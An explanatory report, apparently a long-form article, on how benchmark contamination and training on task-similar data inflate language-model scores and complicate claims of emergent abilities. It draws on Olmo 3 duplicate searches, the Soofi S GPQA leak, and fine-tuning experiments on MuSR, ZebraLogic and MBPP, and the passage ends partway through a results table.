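# Training on Task-Similar Data and What Benchmark Results Show About Emergent Abilities

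## What do contamination and emergence mean?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers and researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, such as a thousand questions and an answer key. Two disputes concern how to interpret these scores. The first is about contamination, where test items overlap with a model's training data and its score therefore overstates how well it would do on items it has not seen. The second is about emergent abilities, which small models lack and which seem to appear without warning in larger ones. Both disputes depend on how much of a benchmark result comes from training data that resembled the test.

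The thousand questions are a sample, and a score of 80% on them is an estimate that the model would correctly answer about 80% of other questions of the same kind. The estimate is sound only if the model was not trained on the sample, which is why machine learning researchers have long kept test data separate from training data. This was easy with older benchmarks, because each came with a training set that everyone used. It is harder with language models, because their developers choose their own training data, take much of it from the web, and often do not publish it.

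### How models are trained and tested

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts a huge body of text well. The text is split into small pieces called tokens. The resulting model is called a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of one task. It was the usual way to get a model to perform a task until *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3 and made few-shot prompting popular. In few-shot prompting, the tester writes a few solved examples and a new question into the model's input, and the model continues the text. The parameters do not change. In zero-shot prompting, the tester gives an instruction but no solved examples.

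Few-shot scores looked like evidence of general ability because nobody had trained the model for the task, but Brown and colleagues left open in a footnote whether a model learns the task on the spot or "simply recognizes patterns seen during training".

Researchers measure the scale of pretraining in floating-point operations, or FLOPs: single additions and multiplications. The usual estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working back through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter costs about twice as much, another 4N. For D training tokens, the pretraining compute C is therefore

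C ≈ 6 × N × D.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI built to study training and scale. Every model in the family was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, training compute is 6 × 6.9 billion × 0.3 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, which lowers N to 6.4 billion but does not change the rounded result. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about as many training tokens, comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

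Two benchmarks dominate the research on contamination and emergence. MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Students collected them from free online sources, such as practice questions for medical licensing exams. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. An invented item in the same style:

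> Which part of a plant cell carries out photosynthesis?
> (A) Nucleus (B) Chloroplast (C) Vacuole (D) Cell wall
> Answer:

The tester puts up to five solved questions from the same subject before this one. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters it assigns the highest probability. Answering correctly therefore requires both the fact and the ability to connect it to a letter. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure knowledge models pick up in pretraining, so they designed the test for zero-shot and few-shot use only.

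GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Hired writers composed the problems, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. About 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing. There are no options to choose from, so guessing earns next to nothing. Again an invented item:

> A bus carries 28 passengers on each of 3 morning trips and half as many on each of 2 evening trips. How many passengers does it carry that day?

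The answer is 3 × 28 + 2 × 14 = 112. Cobbe and colleagues tried to keep the writers from reusing one template with different names and numbers, as happens in many other datasets. Otherwise, even a test problem that was in no model's training data would differ from older problems only in its names and numbers, and solving it would show little.

### Degrees of overlap

Suppose the bus problem is in the test set. The table lists several ways training data can come close to it, from the closest to the most distant.

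| Overlap with the test item | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The bus problem word for word, perhaps with different line breaks |
| Semantic duplicate | "A press prints 28 posters an hour for 3 hours, then runs at half speed for 2 hours. How many posters does it print?" |
| New item from the same distribution | "Nadia has 60 euros. She buys 4 tickets at 9 euros each and spends a third of the rest on lunch. How much is left?" |
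| Same answer format | A physics exercise on melting ice, with a solution that runs line by line and ends in "Final answer" and a number |

A model trained on an exact duplicate can reproduce 112 without doing any arithmetic. The poster problem shares almost no wording with the bus problem, but the calculation is the same. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The training item may even be more general, such as a lesson on any quantity that runs at full rate for a while and then at half. One real case comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, where a test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that does this by calling itself,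 while the benchmark's own solution uses a stack, so a search for matching strings would be unlikely to connect the two.

Nadia's problem doesn't help with this particular sum, but it gives practice in the general routine of reading a little story, picking out the quantities and chaining a few steps. The physics exercise gives practice only in laying out an answer. That still matters, because an automatic scorer that looks for a number in a fixed place can mark a correct solution wrong when the number is somewhere else.

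The line between semantic duplicates and new items from the same distribution is blurry. School arithmetic problems have a limited number of structures, so a large enough set of problems like Nadia's will include some with the same structure as the bus problem. The term "task-similar data" covers everything on the scale short of a copy.

### Rival names

Researchers divide this scale differently. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for the case in which a benchmark's own questions, reference answers or hidden tests enter training, so that the score reflects recall. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, call much the same thing "test data contamination". Spiesberger and colleagues call contamination by semantic duplicates "soft contamination". They use "shallow generalization" for a particular result of it, in which the gain extends to items of the same benchmark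 that had no duplicate in training, but not to related benchmarks.

Li and Flanigan use "task contamination" to mean that the pretraining data included examples of the task, though not necessarily test items. For example, Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K's training problems for training and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, so a developer who adds them to a pretraining corpus breaks no rule of the benchmark. But if that developer then puts five solved problems in the prompt and reports a "five-shot" result, the label is wrong, because the model has already trained on 7,500 more. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov, et al., 2026) treats this as a milder problem than leaked test items but offers an intuition for why it still matters. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can treat the next as a familiar pattern.

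"Training on the test task" is broader still. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) applies the term to any practice that uses knowledge about the evaluation task during training. This includes mixing question-and-answer data into pretraining. It also includes trying several mixtures of web text and keeping the one that scores best on benchmarks, even though nobody picks out individual task-like examples.

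The newest term, "benchmaxxing", means much the same thing but is less friendly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses it to mean optimizing toward a benchmark without using its test examples, by writing similar problems, tuning to the answer format, or guessing what the grader rewards. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, call it a "subtler failure mode" that standard decontamination (filtering test items out of the data before training) misses. In everyday use it is an accusation. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker explained it as labs "training too hard on benchmarks" in a way that departs from what people care about.

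Of these practices, only the use of actual test items is a clear breach of the rules. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list training on test data, leakage and contamination as "wrongful practices" but write that training on the test task "is not a malpractice". They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, which gave runners an advantage. The organizers did not forbid altitude training, and soon everyone did it. Even a leak can happen without bad intent, because web crawls pick up published test sets by accident, as Brown and colleagues noted about GPT-3. Li and Flanigan describe task contamination as a flaw in the evaluation, and Spiesberger and colleagues credit the labs with good-faith efforts to remove copies. Training on the test task and benchmaxxing are more alike than the judgments of them suggest. For example, a lab that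 writes thousands of new word problems because GSM8K contains word problems fits both descriptions.

None of these labels implies that a model lacks the ability in question. Even if a score is inflated, showing that the ability is absent requires separate evidence. If a model trained on 10,000 problems like Nadia's now solves the bus problem, it can solve school word problems, and its GSM8K score may be a fair estimate of how it would do on more of them. But the score is misleading as a measure of general mathematical reasoning, or as a prediction of how well the model would do on tasks for which no such training data exist. If the training data included an exact duplicate of the test problem, the score is uninformative even about school problems, because the model may have recalled the answer whether or not it could have worked it out unaided.

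### Emergent abilities

Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks do not always improve smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They conclude that such abilities could not have been predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. When accuracy is plotted against pretraining compute, the curve stays flat at chance level and then rises. The point of emergence is the compute at which accuracy first exceeds chance. One of their examples is MMLU, on which Hendrycks and colleagues had found that GPT-3 models with up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, the level of guessing, while the model with 175 billion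 scored 43.9%.

The definition is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, along with Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that the choice of metric may produce the jump. The idea also raised safety concerns, since harmful abilities could in principle appear as unexpectedly as useful ones.

The definition does not require size to be the cause. Wei and colleagues wrote that the threshold for an ability is not fixed and that better training data might lower it. On 14 tasks they cited, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA stayed close to chance with more than twice as many parameters. Better data was one possible reason, but testing each difference between the models separately would have cost too much. Wei and colleagues also assumed that the emergent few-shot tasks were "not explicitly included in pre-training",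 and they listed the relation between emergent tasks and similar training data as an open question.

That open question makes the charts hard to interpret. Suppose one model has 10²² FLOPs of pretraining and a few hundred word problems in its corpus, and a later one has 10²³ FLOPs and a million word problems. The smaller model scores near zero on GSM8K and the larger one does well. A chart of score against compute shows a jump, which a reader will credit to scale, although the data may have caused all of it. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two possible causes vary together and the comparison cannot separate them. It is a realistic worry when a chart mixes models from different years and developers, because their training data differ along with their size.

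All models in the Pythia family trained on the same text in the same order, and Wei and colleagues note that many other families also keep the number of training examples fixed across sizes. Unequal exposure cannot explain a jump between a small and a large model in such a family. The shared data could still affect the model size at which the jump occurs. If the corpus contains only a few word problems, perhaps only the largest model learns enough from them to beat chance. With many more, a much smaller model might also do so.

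## How does task-similar data enter training sets, and how much is there?

Some task-similar data gets into a corpus by accident, because programmers and teachers keep writing the same standard exercises. Developers add much of the rest on purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues date this shift to late 2023, when developers began to mention, in their technical reports, practices that bring pretraining closer to the tests. By 2026, some developers were publishing enough detail to show how much of this data they use.

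### Instruction data in pretraining

Instruction data consist of requests paired with good responses, such as a question with its answer or a programming task with a working solution. Developers once used these pairs only for fine-tuning. Alibaba's Qwen, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 1.7 and the open model MAP-Neo are early examples of models also pretrained on them.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of instruction data in each training phase of Soofi S, a model that a German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens. Instruction data made up 3.5% of the first phase, which ran for about 20 trillion tokens, and 8.5% of the second, which ran for about 6.6 trillion. The first-phase share alone is about 700 billion tokens, more than twice as much text as GPT-3 trained on in total. In a short last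 phase that taught the model to handle long documents, instruction data made up roughly 73% of the pool. Droste and colleagues added instruction data before fine-tuning because it eases the later transition to that step and improves the base model's step-by-step reasoning.

Olmo 3, a later model from the Allen Institute, went through a similar stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of the 100 billion tokens used in this stage. Flan, a collection of older language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions, supplied 5.0% of the tokens, and a newer instruction dataset supplied 1.1%. Several per cent more were worked reasoning, much of it generated by other companies' models.

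Developers also reuse datasets that others have released. The developers of the models Soofi S and EngGPT2 both trained on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes part of that dataset as "MMLU-style general QA". A team that downloads a popular dataset can therefore train on MMLU-style questions without having thought about MMLU.

### Rewritten, filtered and selected text

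Developers can also turn ordinary text into questions and answers. Stability AI did this for StableLM 2, reworking some of its pretraining data to look more like question answering. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA describes how it makes factual questions from Wikipedia articles. It extracts factual statements from an article, then gives each statement and its context to a language model, which writes a short-answer or multiple-choice question. An article on plant cells could easily yield a question like the one about photosynthesis and chloroplasts in the previous section. NVIDIA tested the data on a smaller model during the last 100 billion tokens of training. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that NVIDIA had converted to multiple choice, rose from 40.2% to 50.2%.

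Filtering brings in task-similar data more indirectly. Most web text is of little use for training, so developers grade it with classifiers and keep the better part. Soofi S was trained on the higher grades of a large English web collection, often several times over, and its developers dropped the medium grade entirely. From one German collection, they kept only the tenth of documents that scored highest for educational quality, and went through these 8.4 times in the first phase. Even when nobody selects for a benchmark, a filter that favours educational text will probably favour exercises and explanations, which make up many benchmarks. The filter behind the open dataset DCLM-Baseline goes further and favours web pages that resemble instruction data.

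Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between mixtures of training text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues name Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as models whose developers chose mixtures through extensive trials of this kind. NVIDIA combined selection with imitation in its work on legal text. It assembled a collection of legal datasets, including one with LegalBench, a benchmark of legal tasks, in its name. That dataset contains questions about whether a contract clause is of a given type. NVIDIA then tested the collection on more than 100 LegalBench subtasks, where average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 74.7%, and released it as data that improves legal capabilities. The collection may well improve them, but the evidence comes from the benchmark that some of the data imitate.

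### Practice questions and practice environments

Task-similar data enters training sets most directly through benchmarks. Many benchmarks include a training split, a set of items released for training, such as the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. NVIDIA used the training splits of many public datasets, but not the test splits, as seeds for synthetic questions that keep the structure, subject, difficulty and answer format of the originals. In the terms of the earlier table, this produces many new items from roughly the same distribution as the test.

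NVIDIA tested the effect of the synthetic questions by training a base model on 100 billion more tokens. When the training data included them, accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.8% to 41.9%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, rose only from 64.8% to 66.6%, and the average over mathematics benchmarks barely changed.

Task-similar data also enters through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The tasks and scorer together are called an environment. A benchmark also consists of tasks and a scoring rule, so it takes little work to turn one into the other. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on 21 environments and 37 datasets, including competition mathematics, competition-style programming and the use of software tools.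 *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) presents a later model, for which NVIDIA added tasks where the model acts as a financial analyst, searching company filings and gathering evidence from them. These skills are useful, and benchmarks for AI agents also test them.

### How GPQA got into Soofi S

Test questions can enter training data by accident because of a file label. The second-phase training pool for Soofi S included a small dataset called QA-base, about 0.05% of the pool, which was meant to contain paraphrases, in English and German, of the training splits of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training split. Its whole test set is in a single file labelled "train", the default on the hosting site Hugging Face. The software that built QA-base selected files by label, so it included the test questions, and Soofi S trained on paraphrases of them in both languages.

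Soon after the release, outsiders looking through the published dataset noticed that it contained GPQA. Droste and colleagues confirmed this, withdrew their GPQA scores and checked the other sources. Because of the same mistake, the dataset also contained three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, but they had not reported scores on those.

They tracked the model's benchmark scores throughout training and saw nothing odd. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over the second phase. Scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose 18.3 points in that phase, and scores on the science part of MMLU rose 9.0, so the GPQA gain did not stand out.

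The rise of 11.1 points happens to equal the gain NVIDIA measured on GPQA. GPQA has no training split, so if NVIDIA's rule worked as intended, its seeds should have come entirely from other benchmarks. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the Soofi S figure includes the effect of everything else in the second phase. Even so, nobody could have told from the scores alone which model had trained on reworded test questions.

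### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Finding the leak required access to the data, as does finding semantic duplicates in general. Early estimates came from two studies that searched public corpora such as The Pile and RedPajama for reworded benchmark items. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) covered MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and also fine-tuned a model on reworded items. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) covered two programming benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, and looked at whether models did better on the items with more duplicates in their training data.

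Spiesberger and colleagues ran a similar search on a much larger scale. They chose Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute had published its training data for every stage. The pretraining corpus was too big to process in full, so they drew a 1% sample that preserved each source's share. They added all the data used to turn the base model into an assistant: about two million instruction examples, 260,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. This gave roughly 350 million texts to compare with each test item.

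No judge, human or machine, could read that many pairs, so the next step was to narrow them down. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |a| is the length of a. The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A good embedding model should place the bus problem and the poster problem fairly close together although they share few words.

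Closeness alone does not show that two tasks are the same, however. A task that asks for the largest number in a list is close to one that asks for the smallest, and also to one that asks for the average. The researchers therefore took about 100 of the closest matches for each test item in each dataset and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether the two tasks in each pair were the same, whether one was a special case of the other, or whether they only looked alike. A pair counted as a duplicate if the test task was the same as the training task or a special case of it, but not if the training task covered only part of the test task. For the logic puzzles and mystery stories, the researchers inspected the top matches by hand, then checked for exact copies of the puzzles.

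| Benchmark | Test items | Found in the data searched |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 257 | Semantic duplicates of 100% |
| CodeForces (competitive programming) | 468 | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) | 1,000 | Exact duplicates of at least 49.5% |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 250 | None |

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, gave 78% for CodeForces and 50% for ZebraLogic.

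The reinforcement learning data contained ZebraLogic puzzles with their solutions, even though the Allen Institute used ZebraLogic to evaluate the model. At least 70% of the puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger had a copy in the data. In contrast, nothing in the data closely resembled MuSR's long stories, and the best matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40. A program creates these stories by building a tree of clues and having a language model write a narrative around it.

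Many of the MBPP duplicates cannot have been attempts to beat the benchmark. One MBPP task is to write a function that reverses only the vowels in a word. The search found a Java program that does this, with a comment dating it to 2018, three years before MBPP came out. Reversing vowels is a common exercise that both the benchmark's makers and the Java programmer had picked.

### What counts as a duplicate

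How worrying these percentages are depends on the type of duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues again used a language model, this time to sort 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by type.

| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
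| Mirror-image problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training task more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The last row is the largest for both benchmarks and the most open to dispute. One MBPP problem is to find the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its counterpart in the training data is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The two have the same solution if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing this is arguably part of what the MBPP problem tests. The sum problem is also a textbook exercise that any programming student might know, and few people would say that a student who knew it had seen the exam in advance.

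The CodeForces judge had similarly loose instructions, which were to decide whether training on one problem "could help solve" the other. Under a prompt for re-checking selected matches, a pair counted if the training problem gave "significant algorithmic insight" into a major part of the test problem. Both standards are weaker than the paper's definition, which requires that learning to solve one problem be enough to solve the other. A stricter standard would probably give a figure below 75.9% for CodeForces.

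### How reliable are the numbers?

The researchers checked the judge against their own labels. For CodeForces, they hand-labelled 23 problems in each of six categories and had the judge label each one ten times. Its answers were fairly consistent, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78 (0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means complete agreement). For MBPP, with 20 pairs in most categories, kappa was 0.90. The judge's errors were usually missed duplicates. It rejected 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, but wrongly accepted only 4.3% of those in which the training problem covered only part of the test problem. The researchers therefore argue that the true shares are higher than those they report.

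That argument is weaker than it looks, because an item counts if the judge accepts even one of its many candidates. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one unrelated pair in 100. If its errors are independent, an item with 100 unrelated candidates and no duplicate would still have a 63% chance of being counted (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The judge accepted none of the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, but 23 pairs are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%. For MBPP, about 4.5% of its judgments on unrelated pairs were acceptances.

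The results for the single closest match avoid this problem, because each item has only one chance to be counted by mistake. For MBPP, the closest match was a duplicate for 90% of the items, so the finding that nearly every item has a duplicate is solid. For CodeForces, the share was 28%, and it passed three quarters only when the judge checked the 100 closest matches. Some of that increase must be real, because the closest text by embedding is often not the closest problem, but how much is real depends on how often the judge was wrong.

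The search also probably missed many duplicates. It covered only 1% of the pretraining data, and searching the rest could only have raised the count. The judge saw only about 100 candidates per item from each dataset, which also limited how many duplicates the search could count. It found between a few dozen and about 100 for a typical MBPP item. To estimate the actual rate, the researchers started from the 0.1% of texts most similar to an MBPP item. About 40% of these were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. In the two million instruction examples, that would be about 800 duplicates per item. This seems high for a narrow task like computing the volume of a sphere, and common exercises such as picking the even numbers out of a list probably raise the average.

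The figures for MBPP and ZebraLogic are safe as lower bounds. The CodeForces figure is a lower bound only if one accepts the judge's broad definition of a duplicate. All three figures describe one model, Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues expect higher rates in closed corpora, because those corpora are larger and their owners now produce rewordings on purpose. They warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated just because its developers let others inspect the training data.

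### Why filters miss reworded items

The Allen Institute did filter Olmo 3's data, and so do most large developers. The standard tool is an n-gram filter, which removes a training text if it shares a run of n consecutive words with a test item. The bus problem has 29 words:

> A bus carries 28 passengers on each of 3 morning trips and half as many on each of 2 evening trips. How many passengers does it carry that day?

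A 13-gram filter searches for the 17 different runs of 13 words in this text. Replacing "morning", the 10th word, with "early" and "evening", the 20th, with "late" changes at least one word in every run, so the filter finds no match and lets the text through. A stricter filter that searches for runs of ten words would miss it too. Neither filter would catch the poster problem, because the longest run it shares with the bus problem is two words ("how many" or "does it").

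Spiesberger and colleagues looked up what developers have disclosed about their filters. Anthropic used runs of 20 for Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek used runs of 10 for R1, while GPT-3, Qwen and Olmo 3 all used runs of 13. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 searched for matching substrings. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning, but it does not explain how the filter works. None of the reports mentions filtering with MinHash, a fast method of estimating how many short word sequences two documents share. MinHash compares wording too, so it would also miss text that has the same meaning in different words.

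When the researchers tested filters on the duplicate pairs they had found, the best single method removed about 6.5% of them. An n-gram filter can catch the exact copies of ZebraLogic, though, so most likely nobody had checked the dataset containing them against that benchmark.

An embedding-based filter would catch more duplicates, but no similarity threshold separates them cleanly from other text. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, but was still only 60–85% above 0.8. Deleting everything above 0.8 would remove some harmless text and miss all the duplicates with lower scores, while a lower threshold would remove a lot of ordinary programming material.

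Classifiers trained to recognize duplicates look more promising. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on Gemini's judgments. On held-out pairs, the MBPP classifier found 89% of the duplicates and the CodeForces classifier found 84%. At least 97% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates by Gemini's standard. Each classifier is specific to one benchmark, and a developer would still need an embedding search to pick the candidate pairs.

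After the GPQA incident, the Soofi S team settled for two simpler checks. It now compares every source with a list of files known to be genuine training splits, and it screens the final mixture for n-gram overlap with its benchmarks. The list would have kept GPQA out, but the n-gram screen might well have missed it because the questions in QA-base were paraphrases.

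## How much does training on similar tasks raise scores?

To find out whether duplicates in the training data changed a score, researchers have to train the same model with and without them and compare the results. Spiesberger and colleagues did this on three benchmarks. On one, accuracy rose by about 20 points, even on items that had no duplicate in the fine-tuning data. On another, semantic duplicates made almost no difference.

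### Training on half of a benchmark

The researchers split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, the assistant version of the model, on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. If only the trained half improved, the model had probably remembered particular items, whereas improvement on the held-out half too meant it had learned something the items share. They also tested a second benchmark for a related skill, as a control, to see whether the gain extended further. The controls were True Detective (more detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

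They made the semantic duplicates differently for each benchmark. For MuSR, they kept the tree of clues behind each murder mystery and had GPT-4 write a new story around it. In two other versions, they also changed one or all of the branches that do not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or swapped the categories, so that a puzzle about colours became one about shapes. For MBPP, they used 427 tasks, more than the 257 in the test set, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write five new wordings and five new Python solutions for each task. Every solution had to pass the task's tests and differ clearly from the others.

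The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Similar text" means the texts in Olmo 3's training data whose embeddings were closest to those of the benchmark's items, excluding duplicates.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Trained half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates (three versions) | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
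| MuSR | Similar text | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates (one or two changes) | 36.0–39.2 | 36.0–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates (all three changes) | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar text | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
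| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar text | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The MuSR result fits the definition of shallow generalization best. Accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves of the benchmark, and training on rewritten stories raised it as much as training on exact copies. Accuracy on True Detective stayed at about 28%. Scores on six other benchmarks of science questions and everyday reasoning also barely changed, so the training neither damaged the model nor improved it in general.

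The size of the MuSR gain also depends on which model wrote the solutions. Olmo 3 trained on worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR. When the researchers instead used solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, Olmo 3 reached only 81–83%. In both cases, Olmo 3 scored slightly below the model that wrote the solutions. The 20-point gain therefore reflects both the duplicates and the good worked solutions. A duplicate found on the web with a bare answer, or none, might raise scores much less.

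On ZebraLogic, only training on exact copies raised accuracy. Training on semantic duplicates did not change accuracy on the held-out half, and training on puzzles with all three changes lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 8.9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively attribute this to how much the changed puzzles differ from the originals. Swapping colours for shapes changes the teacher's reasoning as well as the puzzle, and each additional change makes the training data less similar to the test.

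The ZebraLogic result is also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles during reinforcement learning, so many "held-out" items were not new to it. Its scores at earlier stages give a rough idea of how much those copies helped. It scored 18% after instruction fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the response pairs, so they attribute the 10.4-point rise at that stage to better general logical reasoning. They think the copies probably caused the later 4.5-point rise, though the rest of the reinforcement learning data may have contributed.

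MBPP is an exception to the pattern of shallow generalization. Training on exact copies raised scores on the trained half by 16.6 points and on the held-out half by only 2.4, which looks like memorization. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points and on HumanEval by 11.7. Each half has only about 210 tasks, which gives every score a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance could account for much of the 7.2-point gain on the held-out half. The HumanEval gain is harder to dismiss. Both benchmarks test the writing of short Python functions, and the duplicates' solutions were varied and had a comment above each line of code, so training on them may have taught the model to program better.

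### Why similar text did not help

Spiesberger and colleagues used the similar texts to test whether any text on the right topic would raise scores, which would mean the gains had little to do with duplicates. These texts changed MuSR and MBPP scores by less than three points and lowered ZebraLogic accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%. The team concludes that topical similarity does not explain the gains.

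Training on the duplicates more likely taught the model a procedure that works for the whole benchmark. Every MuSR murder mystery comes from the same program and has two suspects. The murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity, while the innocent suspect lacks one of these and has some suspicious but irrelevant trait. A model that has studied a hundred worked examples can learn to check each suspect for the three conditions and ignore the irrelevant trait. This procedure works equally well on the next hundred mysteries, but it doesn't help with a detective story that a human author constructed differently. Logic grid puzzles have no comparable shortcut because each one needs its own long chain of deductions, which may be why ZebraLogic scores rose so little after training on semantic duplicates.

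The comparison has weak points, however. Nothing in the corpus closely resembled a MuSR story, so the null result there shows only that loosely related text does not help. The comparison did not test closer matches that are not duplicates, such as new murder mysteries from the same program. For ZebraLogic, the closest texts were mostly easy puzzles, and training on those may have taught the model to stop reasoning too early. The comparison is also fair only if the similar texts came with solutions as good as those written for the duplicates, since the choice of teacher alone changed MuSR scores by about five points.

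In the MBPP experiment, training on semantic duplicates gave scores on held-out tasks 4.8 points higher than training on similar text, a difference of about one standard error. So the evidence that the training data must contain duplicates, and not just tasks of the same kind, comes mainly from MuSR, where no tasks of the same kind were available for comparison.

### A more realistic dose

Training a model only on duplicates exposes it to far more of them than any developer would include by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they mixed duplicates into ordinary instruction data at the rate they had estimated from Olmo 3.

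For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates. Assuming there were none among the rest, that gives a rate of 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples (0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004). The researchers applied this rate to MuSR, using 10,000 instruction examples and half of MuSR's mysteries, or 125 items. They replaced 500 of the instruction examples with four duplicates of each item. Duplicates therefore made up 5% of the data, although each item had only four.

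They fine-tuned three base models on this mixture, on a clean set without duplicates, and on a set with four exact copies of each of the 125 items. Each model went through its data ten times, with settings close to those the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 125 held-out mysteries.

| Model | Before | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
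|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
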